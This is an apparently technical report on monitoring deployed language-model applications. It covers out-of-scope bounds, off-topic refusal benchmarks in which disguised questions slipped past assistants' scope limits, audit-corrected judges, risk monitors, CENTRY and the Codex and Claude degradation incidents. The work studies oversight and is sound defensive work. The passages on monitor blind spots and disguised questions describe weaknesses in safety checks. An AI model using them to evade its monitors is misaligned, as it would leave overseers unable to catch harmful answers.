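Testing gives an upper limit, p_test, for the probability of an unsafe output in scope. Testing can't do the same for out-of-scope use, because the possible inputs are endless and nobody can draw a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst and count every out-of-scope output as unsafe. The unknown probability becomes 1, and the equation becomes a bound:

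p(unsafe) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Their example is a program that looks at camera images so that a car stops at stop signs. The dangerous failure is missing a stop sign without warning, and its probability should be at most 0.002. If the car never left its scope, public streets in Germany, the developers could show by testing that the program meets this target. They want 99.99% confidence, so the program has to miss the sign in fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs. Missing 200 would give a measured rate of exactly 0.002, but the true rate could easily be higher.

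In reality, the car might cross into France, or Germany might introduce a new design of stop sign. Kläs and colleagues suppose that records of where cars have been, together with expert judgement, put p_out at 0.0005. This holds only for a particular date, since streets and signs gradually change and p_out rises with time. The tested failure rate then has to satisfy:

p_test ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

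That lowers the number of signs the program may miss in the test to about 105. Out-of-scope use in 1 case in 2,000 takes up a quarter of the permitted risk. If p_out were above 0.002, the program couldn't meet the target even with a perfect test result.

Warnings can win some of this back. Suppose another program marks doubtful readings, and the car responds to a mark by slowing down or asking the driver to take over. In a test with about 200 missed signs, it catches 85 of them. That is 42.5%, but with so few cases the developers can claim only about 30% at their level of confidence. Only failures that escape detection now count as unsafe:

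p(unsafe) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) × (1 − p_detect) + p_out

With p_detect at 0.30, the highest acceptable p_test rises to about 0.0021. Kläs and colleagues write the in-scope factor as 1 − p_out − p_detect, which leaves out the product of the two probabilities and makes the bound slightly too low. In this example, the factor is 0.6995 instead of 0.69965, which doesn't change the rounded result. The difference would matter for an application that is often used out of scope. If p_out were 20%, the factor would be 0.5 instead of 0.56.

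The car can also detect some out-of-scope use. Suppose half of it happens outside Germany, and a GPS check catches 99% of those cases. The check then catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use, which reduces the last term of the bound from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. The acceptable p_test rises to about 0.0025. It can exceed the overall target of 0.002 because the car now handles some of the failures safely.

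The calculation so far assumes that the test data are correct. If people labelled 1 image in 1,000 wrongly, each wrong label could in the worst case hide a missed sign, so Kläs and colleagues subtract another 0.001:

| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable failure rate in testing | The same with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
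| Detection of failures as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of out-of-scope use as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

All these figures are illustrations, not measurements from a real car. The 99.99% confidence applies only to the figures from testing. The out-of-scope share depends partly on expert opinion, which Kläs and colleagues want to be deliberately pessimistic. Still, the calculation requires the developers to state how much out-of-scope use they expect, whereas a plain test result would let them assume there is none.

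### Why a general detector earns no credit

The GPS check counts in the calculation, but Kläs and colleagues don't give the same credit to a general out-of-scope detector, such as a program that flags unfamiliar images.

It is difficult to measure what share of out-of-scope inputs such a detector catches. Developers have plenty of examples from inside the scope, so they can measure how often it raises a false alarm. But they don't have a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and if they collect some examples, the result depends on which ones they choose. If Fraunhofer IESE had set its threshold at 0.5, its method would have caught every batch of house numbers and none of the street scenes. Neither result predicts how much it would catch on the road.

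A location check avoids this problem because it looks for one known kind of departure from the tested conditions. Any location outside Germany is out of scope, and developers can use existing data to estimate how often cars cross the border and how often GPS is wrong. However, the check cannot detect a new stop sign design inside Germany.

Kläs and colleagues still recommend general detectors as a last line of defence that may catch something nobody thought of, but they wouldn't quantify that benefit in a safety argument.

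### Language, age and purpose in a chat application

Some conditions of a chat application, like the car's location, can be listed in advance and checked automatically. The provider can list the languages it has tested, run a language-identification program on every message, and measure how often that program is wrong. It can also list age groups, but the age in an account may be false, and the user may not be the patient, as when a mother asks whether her six-year-old can have half a tablet.

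It is much harder to set limits on what users may use the application for. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about configuring the software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the answer would be out of scope even if it were medically correct. That boundary is fairly clear, but a user could ask the medicines assistant "Can I take ibuprofen for this rash?", which is both a question about taking a medicine and a request for a diagnosis.

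Suppose tests have established that at most 1 in 10,000 of the medicines assistant's in-scope conversations contains a harmful answer. Of its million conversations a month, 15,000 are in other languages and 5,000 are in English but for another purpose, so p_out is 2%. Under the bound, up to 98 in-scope conversations and all 20,000 out-of-scope ones could contain harmful answers each month.

If a language check catches 99% of the 15,000 foreign-language conversations and sends those users to a pharmacist, only 150 still count towards the bound. The 5,000 conversations with another purpose also still count, and the bound is 5,248. The true number is probably far lower, since most off-topic conversations are harmless. But the provider can't use the bound to claim a lower number until it can recognise those conversations or show that the assistant handles them safely.

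### How well programs recognise an off-topic request

The simplest approach is to instruct the model to refuse anything outside its purpose. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OffTopicEval* by giving language models the instructions for 21 assistants, such as one for bank customers and one that schedules medical appointments. They then asked each assistant suitable questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of factual exam questions. They also had another model disguise the off-topic questions as something the assistant should answer.

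| Model (in English) | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is of little use now, but the spread is more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about ten times as likely to refuse a disguised question as a plain one, which could not have been predicted from its almost perfect score on suitable questions. A provider has to test its own combination of model and instructions.

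Conditions of use can also interact, so a purpose check that works in one language may not work in another. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. Earlier messages can also affect refusals. Llama-3.3, given instructions for a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question.

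Stricter instructions can help, but they can also make a model refuse suitable questions. Lei and colleagues added a line to each user message telling the model to focus on its original instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of suitable questions, down from 97%. A medicines assistant that turned away four in ten people with a proper question about their dose would also put people at risk.

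Kläs and colleagues' objection still holds despite the high scores. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible off-topic questions to test them all. Exam questions are a convenient sample, but they are not much like the off-topic questions people ask a medicines assistant. Many exam questions are also harmless to answer. Lei and colleagues count answering any forbidden question as a loss of control, which is a stricter standard than safety.

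Providers can also put a separate detector in front of the model. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built one that learns only from in-scope examples. As a small language model processes a text, the detector records which features are most active in each layer and which features tend to follow them in the next. An unusual sequence suggests an unfamiliar kind of text.

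Texts from a completely different source were much easier to recognise than texts in the same style on a neighbouring topic. On a collection of 150 narrowly defined requests, performance fell sharply with the smaller of the two models tested. Shaheen and Mendelson think this is because many different requests activate the same broad features. This is a problem for the medicines assistant, whose off-topic requests will often closely resemble on-topic ones. A request for a diagnosis can contain almost the same words as a question about a dose.

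Other researchers train detectors on examples written by a language model. According to *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), nobody can list all off-topic prompts by hand, and developers often can't collect real ones before release. *Backprompting* (2025) uses generated examples to train detectors of health advice, and aims to make them resemble the text a live application would receive.

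*Fence* (2026) starts from each application's definition of its topic. One program writes examples, another tries to distinguish them from real ones, and the first program's instructions are revised over repeated rounds. Small models trained on the resulting examples performed better than large models given only instructions. Invented examples can make a better detector, but they reflect a language model's predictions of what users will ask, so they don't provide the missing representative sample.

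### Sampling what lies outside

Kläs and colleagues discuss arguments that developers make largely before release. Once an application is in use, the provider can take a random sample of real conversations and have people decide which are out of scope. This supplies the sample that the developers lacked, at least for current use.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the medicines assistant's conversations only to identify their purpose, which is quicker than checking the medical content and doesn't require a pharmacist. They should find about 50 with some other purpose. If the detector had flagged 40 of these, the provider could claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least two thirds of such conversations. That would reduce the 5,000 unexplained conversations in the bound to about 1,700, provided the assistant responds safely to a flag.

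A pharmacist could also read some of the out-of-scope conversations and estimate how many contain a harmful answer. Replacing the assumption that all of them do with this estimate would probably tighten the bound much more, because the assumption is very pessimistic.

The sample describes only the month it came from. If a popular video led people to ask the assistant how much of their own medicine to give a dog, a new kind of out-of-scope use could suddenly appear, and the detector's measured success on last month's conversations wouldn't apply to it. Neither the language check nor the list of medicines would flag these messages.

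## Detecting change when correct answers are not known

A provider can compare this month's conversations with last month's to find changes it did not anticipate, such as the questions about dogs. Telling whether the answers have become less safe is much harder, because hardly any conversations have a verified label.

### Inputs, right answers and the application

The inputs can change, which engineers call data drift. In winter more people ask the medicines assistant about cold remedies, so more of them may end up like the man with flu, even if the assistant answers every question as it did in summer.

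The right answer to the same question can also change, which engineers call concept drift. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller on 1 March, giving the old figure after that date is dangerous.

The provider may also change the application. For example, an instruction to write shorter answers might cause the model to omit the question about what else the user is taking.

The provider can detect a change in the application by asking it the same few hundred questions every day and marking the answers against a fixed key. A lasting fall in the score must then come from the application. The provider has to send the questions the way users do, though, or the test can miss faults like those in Anthropic's coding assistant.

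Neither the daily test nor a comparison of inputs would reveal the new maximum dose, so someone has to keep checking the official leaflets. Users would ask the same questions, the assistant would give the same answers, and the test would mark them correct because its answer key would also be out of date.

Naveed and colleagues report that teams without correct answers use changes in the inputs or in the model's outputs as stand-ins for performance. Neither the inputs nor the outputs would change while the assistant gave out the old dose.

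### Comparing two months of inputs

A two-sample comparison tests whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would produce. Suppose voice use rises from 10.0% of conversations in one month to 10.1% in the next, with 1,000,000 conversations in each. The provider divides the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance alone:

z = (0.101 − 0.100) / √(0.1005 × 0.8995 × (1/1,000,000 + 1/1,000,000)) ≈ 2.4

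Here 0.1005 is the voice share in both months together. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so this rise does.

The increase of 1,000 voice conversations may harm nobody. If harmful answers are equally common in voice and text, the expected number of them doesn't change. Even if they were ten times as common in voice (10 per 10,000, compared with 1 per 10,000 in text), the shift would add only about one harmful answer a month.

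The value of *z* depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With 10,000 conversations a month, the same rise would give a *z* of only 0.24. On a very large service, almost every month will differ significantly from the one before. If 200 people asked how much of their own medicine to give a dog, all 200 answers might be dangerous, but the figures for language, input mode and message length would barely change.

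The formula also treats every conversation as independent. If each user had two conversations a month, always in the same input mode, the provider would have only 500,000 independent observations a month, and *z* would fall to about 1.7. A provider that tests dozens of features every month also risks false alarms from repeated testing.

It helps to decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter, for example two percentage points of voice use, and to ignore smaller ones even if they are statistically significant. But the size of a change doesn't measure its harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning should respond to changes that make a model substantially worse and ignore benign ones. Their tests therefore track the model's errors instead of its inputs, which requires at least some correct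 answers, even if they arrive late.

### Estimating unsafe answers from a small audit

A provider can get those correct answers from an audit, in which a pharmacist checks a random sample of conversations. It can also have a language model judge every conversation, which is cheap but less reliable. Combining the two gives a better estimate than either alone.

Suppose the provider wants to know how often the medicines assistant leaves out a warning that the leaflet requires. Such answers are unsafe in a broad sense and far more common than the 100 harmful ones. The automatic judge marks 0.40% of all conversations as unsafe. A pharmacist audits 2,000 conversations at random and marks 14 of them, or 0.70%, while the judge marks 9 of the same 2,000, or 0.45%. On average, then, the judge's rate is 0.25 percentage points too low, and the provider adds that difference to the overall figure:

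0.40% + (0.70% − 0.45%) = 0.65%

The earlier correction for a detector's mistakes relied on its sensitivity and specificity in a previous test. This one measures the judge's average error on the current month's conversations, so even a poor judge doesn't bias the result. If the judge were twice as strict, its rate would rise both overall and in the audit, and subtracting one from the other would cancel out the increase.

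The sampling error depends on how often the pharmacist and the judge disagree about individual conversations. Suppose they agree on 7 unsafe answers, the pharmacist marks 7 others, and the judge marks 2 others. They disagree about 9 conversations, and the standard error of the correction is:

√((9/2,000 − 0.0025²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points

The judge's rate, measured over a million conversations, adds almost no further error. A rough 95% range for the estimate is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 0.36% to 0.94%. The pharmacist's 14 cases alone would give an estimate of 0.70%, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points and a range of 0.33% to 1.07%. Without the judge, the pharmacist would have to read about 3,100 conversations instead of 2,000 to match the combined estimate's precision.

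| Unsafe answers that both marked | Conversations on which they disagreed | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.11 points |
| 7 | 9 | 0.15 points |
| 0 | 23 | 0.24 points |

In every row, the pharmacist marks 14 conversations, the judge marks 9, and the estimate is 0.65%. But if the pharmacist and the judge never mark the same conversation, the combined estimate is less precise than the pharmacist's figure alone. Readers can't see this loss of precision if a provider reports only the two overall rates.

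The method helps much less with the rarest harms. If 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, there is an 82% chance that an audit of 2,000 answers contains no harmful ones. The pharmacist could then correct only the judge's false alarms.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses this kind of estimate to raise an alarm. At each time step, the monitor receives a few cases with verified labels and a larger number without. Another model predicts a label for every case. The monitor also needs labelled data from a period when the application was working acceptably.

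A weight, η, controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. For the audit above, the estimate would be:

0.70% + η × (0.40% − 0.45%)

With η = 1, the estimate is the 0.65% calculated earlier. With η = 0, it uses only the pharmacist's figure, not the judge's. Zhang and colleagues set η from recent data, and η is larger when the predicted errors match the verified ones more closely. Setting η before seeing the current data keeps the estimate unbiased.

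The monitor averages the estimates from all the time steps so far. It then calculates a lower bound for that running average and an upper bound for the error rate in normal conditions, and raises an alarm when:

lower bound now > upper bound in normal conditions + tolerated increase

If the medicines assistant had an upper bound of 0.7% in normal conditions and the provider tolerated an increase of 0.3 percentage points, the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed 1.0%.

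The guarantee limits the overall chance of a false alarm, even if the provider checks after every time step, as with the betting test for complaints. That chance is at most the sum of the probabilities that the two bounds are wrong. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 5% chance of error in the bound for normal conditions and 20% in the bound for the running average, so a monitor on a healthy application would have at most a 25% chance of ever raising an alarm. They don't guarantee that the monitor will detect a harmful change by any particular time.

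The guarantee is called "assumption-free" because it holds however inaccurate the predicted labels are and however conditions change. But it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to come from the same traffic.

In their language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from standard tests. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that a different model had failed. Each step supplied one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The true running error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at around step 500, compared with around step 530 for an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses only labelled cases. Using predicted labels therefore reduced the number of human labels needed to detect the problem, counted from step 280, from about 250 to about 220.

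With the adjustable weight, the alarm came earlier when a better judge supplied the labels, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. In an image-recognition test with gradually increasing noise, the error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at around step 760 and the labelled-only one at around step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels from the test period, never raised one.

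These gains are real but modest because adding predictions widens the range of values that the estimate can take, which loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues show that predictions speed up detection only when they reduce the variance enough to make up for this. The experiments also involved frequent errors. With one label per step, a monitor would take a very long time to provide any information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

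The running average is a bigger problem for safety. Suppose the medicines assistant omits a required warning in 0.5% of conversations for a year, and then an update doubles the rate to 1%. If the provider tolerates an increase of 0.25 points, the average since monitoring began will take another 12 months to reach the 0.75% limit, even with perfect measurement. Zhang and colleagues say their method is meant to detect persistent deterioration, and other methods track the current error rate. The provider could also restart the monitor after each update, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

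### Stopping an answer while the model is writing it

An alarm about the average error rate comes too late to protect someone who is already reading a dangerous answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a single output while a language model is producing it. After each step, which can be a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, another model scores how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The application could then stop the output, run a stronger check or send the output to a person for review.

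To set the threshold, the provider needs a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs that people or programs have already labelled as safe or unsafe. In the simpler of two methods, it chooses the highest threshold that satisfies:

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × (share of safe outputs flagged) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ permitted false alarm rate

With 999 safe outputs and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of those outputs. This keeps the rate within 5% on average over the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. The stricter method keeps the rate within 5% for all but a chosen small share of those sets, but it needs a threshold that flags fewer of the safe outputs, and usually more data.

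In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B worked through mathematics problems step by step. Claude solved 90% correctly and Mistral 26%. Both threshold methods kept false alarms within their limits, and they caught wrong solutions about halfway through on average. The researchers compared them with e-valuators, which accumulate evidence from all the scores so far. Some e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but much later, and one version exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings.

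The share of bad outputs the monitor caught depended mainly on the model that supplied the scores. On FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs when it used a scorer trained for that collection. It caught less than 80% when it used Llama Guard, a general safety model, on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. For mathematics solutions, with a permitted false alarm rate of around 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong ones using a separate scorer and about half using Mistral's own confidence in each word fragment, which takes less computation.

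These false alarm rates are far too high for the medicines assistant. Even a rate of 5% would interrupt about 50,000 harmless conversations a month to catch at most 100 harmful ones.

The provider can instead limit missed detections. Schirmer and colleagues believe no earlier monitoring tool for language models guarantees such a limit. In the mathematics test, setting a low limit on misses produced a high false alarm rate, particularly for Claude. Calibration is also difficult when harm is rare. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 5% of harmful answers on average, the provider needs at least 19 labelled examples of them, and complaints about the assistant supply about two a month. Those examples would also overrepresent the kinds of harm that users notice.

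Both guarantees depend on the calibration set resembling current use. If users ask many more questions about cold remedies in winter, the guarantees may no longer hold at the old threshold, and the monitor won't show this.

Catching a wrong answer halfway through may still be too late, because the user could already have read the wrong dose. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) suggests that an alarm can be fairly good at recognising failures but useless at predicting them. One alarm based on repeated text caught between 18% and 78% of cases after the failure had begun, depending on the model and the setting, but gave advance warning in no more than about 2%. The medicines assistant could avoid this problem by withholding each answer until the check is complete, though this would delay the answer slightly.

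### CENTRY and hidden sources of risk

The monitors described so far estimate whether something is wrong. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes one that would also infer where the risk comes from and change the application in response. Using only the application's inputs and outputs, it maintains estimates of three hidden quantities: the risks due to the application's datasets, hardware and models. It treats these risks as changing slowly and has a separate, faster estimate for ordinary fluctuations in conversation.

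In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, updates its estimates of the hidden risks, and chooses an intervention. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability CENTRY had assigned to what happened, so an unlikely event scores high.

The worked example also involves a medicines assistant, but one that serves clinicians. A clinician asks about using two medicines together, and the assistant replies that "no special review or monitoring is needed", without citing a source. In normal use, 96% of its answers to such questions are cautious and 4% are confident and unsourced like this one. The surprise is therefore −ln(0.04), or 3.22, which exceeds the chosen threshold of 2.5.

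CENTRY then estimates the three hidden risks. Each has a rating between 0 and 1, which in this example is the probability that the hidden quantity is above zero:

| Source of risk | Rating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Models | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Because the first rating is above 0.9, CENTRY applies its strongest intervention on data. It disables a poorly documented source that the assistant had been retrieving information from, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

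The example shows how the arithmetic works, but not that CENTRY can find the cause of a bad answer. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they assumed the probabilities and the estimates of hidden risk instead of deriving them from data, and that the example is not a validated model of clinical risk. The 0.977 follows directly from an assumed average of 0.50 and standard deviation of 0.25.

The example's figures also imply many flags in normal use. If 4% of answers to such questions are confident and unsourced when the application is working normally, the threshold will flag all of them. People ask this report's invented assistant about taking two medicines together in 8,000 conversations a month, so that would mean 320 flags a month. Surprise is also a poor guide to harm, because an application can be wrong in its usual way. For example, both answers given to the man with flu were ordinary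 for the application.

Banerjee and Raju support the design with 28 theorems and state the assumptions behind them. For example, CENTRY can identify the right source of risk only if problems with data, hardware and models affect the application's behaviour in distinguishable ways. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. A vague answer from the medicines assistant could come from a poor leaflet or a poor model, and might look the same in either case.

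The theorem on detection delay assumes even more. It gives a finite average time for detecting a sustained rise in one hidden risk, but only if the program has accurate information about the new conditions, and uses it correctly, from the moment they begin. In real use, most of the difficulty is discovering that conditions have changed. Another theorem bounds the expected change in risk after an intervention, given how likely the intervention is to work. Banerjee and Raju say the provider has to establish this likelihood separately.

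The worked example doesn't test any of these assumptions. Banerjee and Raju describe experiments that could test them, such as degrading the data while keeping the hardware and model as constant as possible, then checking that only the data rating rises. They also want CENTRY to learn from its own explanations only after later evidence has supported them. Without positive results from experiments like these, a provider has little reason to rely on CENTRY's ratings when deciding which part of a medical application to switch off.

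### Errors that more data won't fix

The audit corrects the automatic judge's errors only when the pharmacist can recognize them. Suppose a voice user asks about Lamictal, an epilepsy medicine, and the assistant transcribes it as Lamisil, which treats fungal infections. The transcript shows a question about Lamisil and a correct answer to it. The judge and the pharmacist both mark the answer as safe, so the audit makes no correction for this error. The pharmacist would have to listen to the recording to catch it.

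A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular group. Suppose the judge's rate is too low by 0.15 points for text conversations and by 1.15 points for voice conversations. If 10% of conversations are by voice, the average error is the 0.25 points found earlier. Adding 0.25 points to the judge's rate for voice would still leave it 0.9 points too low, underestimating the danger to those users.

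An audit can give a wrong estimate if it isn't representative. With the same figures, if the pharmacist could read only text conversations, the provider would add 0.15 points and report 0.55% instead of 0.65%. Auditing 200,000 text conversations would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Privacy rules can make an audit unrepresentative, for instance if staff may read only the conversations that users have submitted as feedback. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues then fails too, because the labelled cases no longer come from the same traffic as the rest.

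Some harm appears too slowly to be labelled promptly. A pharmacist can often recognise a dangerous dose from the text, but a growing dependence on a companion chatbot may show only over months, in conversations that each look harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to work with labels that arrive late, but a label that arrives after six weeks describes the application as it was six weeks ago, and the provider may have changed it since.

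A provider that acts on its monitor also changes what it is measuring. Suppose it starts using the automatic judge as a filter, so that users never see an answer the judge flags. The share of delivered answers that the judge flags would drop from 0.40% to zero, but about 0.35% of conversations would still contain an unsafe answer, because the judge missed 7 of the 14 unsafe answers in the audit. The provider could detect this only with a new audit, and the judge could no longer make that audit's estimate more precise, because it would mark every delivered answer as safe.

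The provider also no longer sees what would have happened if users had received the blocked answers. It can save those answers and ask a pharmacist to assess a sample, which at least shows roughly how many were unsafe. This kind of review works less well for agents. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether the user needed the files, and the rest of the session goes differently than it would have.

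## Combining feedback with conditions of use to find a cause

An alarm, a rise in complaints or a bad audit result shows the provider that something is wrong, but not what to repair. To find the cause, the provider usually links each complaint to a record of the conditions in which the problem occurred, compares complaint rates across conditions, reproduces the failure, and then reverses the suspected change to see whether the failure stops.

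### Attaching conditions to complaints

The record should contain the conditions of use, such as software version and input mode, and the server that answered. The application should attach this record automatically when a user presses the report button, because users can't know which server they reached.

OpenAI built this kind of link during an investigation. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse, but the company saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team extended its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It also encouraged users to send more reports so that it could notice an unusual number from any one group of servers.

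A good record of the conditions of use can quickly rule out a suspected cause. During the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, some users blamed the lower default for reasoning effort. One of them sent in the IDs of five bad sessions. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that every request in those sessions had been sent with high effort, so the default couldn't be the cause. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. He suspected adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. The user tried this and still got poor results, but another user said it made a huge difference.

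Five sessions chosen because they were bad aren't enough to answer the question, because Cherny would also need to know how often the model gave a correct answer without reasoning.

### Comparing rates within each condition

Comparing complaint rates by server can reveal a fault that barely changes the total. Suppose a faulty server handles 8,000 of the medicines assistant's conversations a month, or 0.8%, and its users complain ten times as often as everyone else. Total complaints rise from 950 a month to about 1,018, a 7% increase that could be mistaken for a busy month. But the faulty server's conversations draw 76 complaints, when about 8 would be normal.

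If the provider splits the data too finely, some combinations of conditions will look alarming by chance. Five software versions, four devices, two input modes and ten languages make 400 combinations, with an average of 2.4 complaints each. The provider can instead look at one condition at a time and check any suspicious result against the next month's complaints.

OpenAI's team trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention, or how many people keep using Codex, to many conditions together: the AI model, software version, operating system, time of day, servers, hardware and subscription. Retention data covers people who never complain, but users may also stop because they have finished work for the day. The team therefore also ran a set of tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the retention data gave some support to this result. OpenAI removed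 these machines.

### When the mix changes

An overall complaint rate can rise even if no part of the application gets worse. The medicines assistant's 9.5 complaints per 10,000 conversations are an average of the rates for text (5) and voice (50), weighted by use:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5

If voice use grows to 20% and both rates stay the same, it becomes:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14

At that rate, a million conversations a month produce 1,400 complaints instead of 950. An engineer who saw only the total might spend weeks looking for a bad update.

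To check for this, the provider can apply the new rates to the old mix. Here that gives 9.5 again, so the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. The check can also reveal an improvement that the overall rate hides. If the rates had fallen to 4 for text and 40 for voice while voice use doubled, the overall rate would still have risen, to 11.2, but with the old mix it would have been 7.6.

Codex also had a mix effect. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can handle, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Tibo reports that a growing share of sessions used it, and that performance in tests fell with each compaction in a session. The average session could therefore get worse even if Codex handled each kind of session as well as before. OpenAI attributed the complaints to a combination of such shifts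 in behaviour and several smaller problems, and found no single large fault.

A mix effect can be harmful. If speaking to the medicines assistant causes mistakes, moving another 100,000 conversations to voice exposes more people to them. The provider still has to find out why voice users complain more.

### Does voice cause the complaints?

Voice users may differ from text users in ways that have nothing to do with speech recognition. They may be older, for instance, or ask about different medicines. One way to investigate is to compare matched cases, meaning voice and text conversations that are alike in other respects. Suppose the provider splits the month's complaints by age:

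| | Text conversations | Text complaints per 10,000 | Voice conversations | Voice complaints per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 65 and over | 100,000 | 21 | 70,000 | 68 |
| All ages | 900,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 50 |

Older people complain more in both modes, and they have most of the voice conversations. If text users had the same mix of ages as voice users, they would make 15.6 complaints per 10,000 (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 21). So voice draws about three times as many complaints as text from people of similar age, not ten times. The provider could match on language and medicine too, but it can't match on anything it doesn't record, such as whether the user was in a hurry.

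Replaying inputs removes the differences between users. An engineer takes 200 recorded questions that the assistant answered wrongly, has a person transcribe them, and gives the assistant the corrected text. The engineer also reruns the original machine transcripts, because the assistant's answers vary and some would be right on a second attempt anyway. If the assistant gets 90 wrong with the machine transcripts and 15 wrong with the corrected text, better transcription prevents about 75 failures in 200. Without the second run, the engineer might blame speech recognition for 185 failures.

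Replay works best for the first question in a conversation. Later questions depend on the answers the user already got, so a changed answer would have led to a different conversation. Replay also can't show what people do with an answer.

The best evidence comes from random assignment. A staged release, in which a new feature reaches some users before others, doesn't provide this by itself, because people who install updates early may differ from those who wait. Suppose the provider instead offers voice to a random half of its new users, and each half has 500,000 conversations. The half with voice uses it for 10% of conversations and makes 9.5 complaints per 10,000. The other half makes 6.5. Only a tenth of conversations could have caused the difference of 3, so the extra complaints per 10,000 voice conversations are:

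(9.5 − 6.5) / 0.10 = 30

The raw gap between voice and text was 45. Matching by age reduced it to about 34, and the trial suggests that voice itself causes roughly 30. The provider has to compare everyone who was offered voice with everyone who wasn't, because comparing only those who chose to speak would bring back the original problem. The calculation also assumes that offering voice affects complaints only through people's use of it. That would be false if people who find typing difficult left when they couldn't speak.

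But the trial measures complaints, and users would report only about one of the roughly 50 harmful answers in each half. A pharmacist would learn more about harm by reviewing the replayed recordings.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In early August 2025 some Claude users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults that overlapped in time.

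| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected | Reversed or repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Wrong characters appeared in answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most likely next word could disappear from consideration | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |

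The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers sent many more requests to the wrong place, and the share reached its peak of 16% two days later. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to it.

The error looks much bigger when counted by person. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a steady 0.8%, if each request were independent, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. Requests weren't independent, though, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

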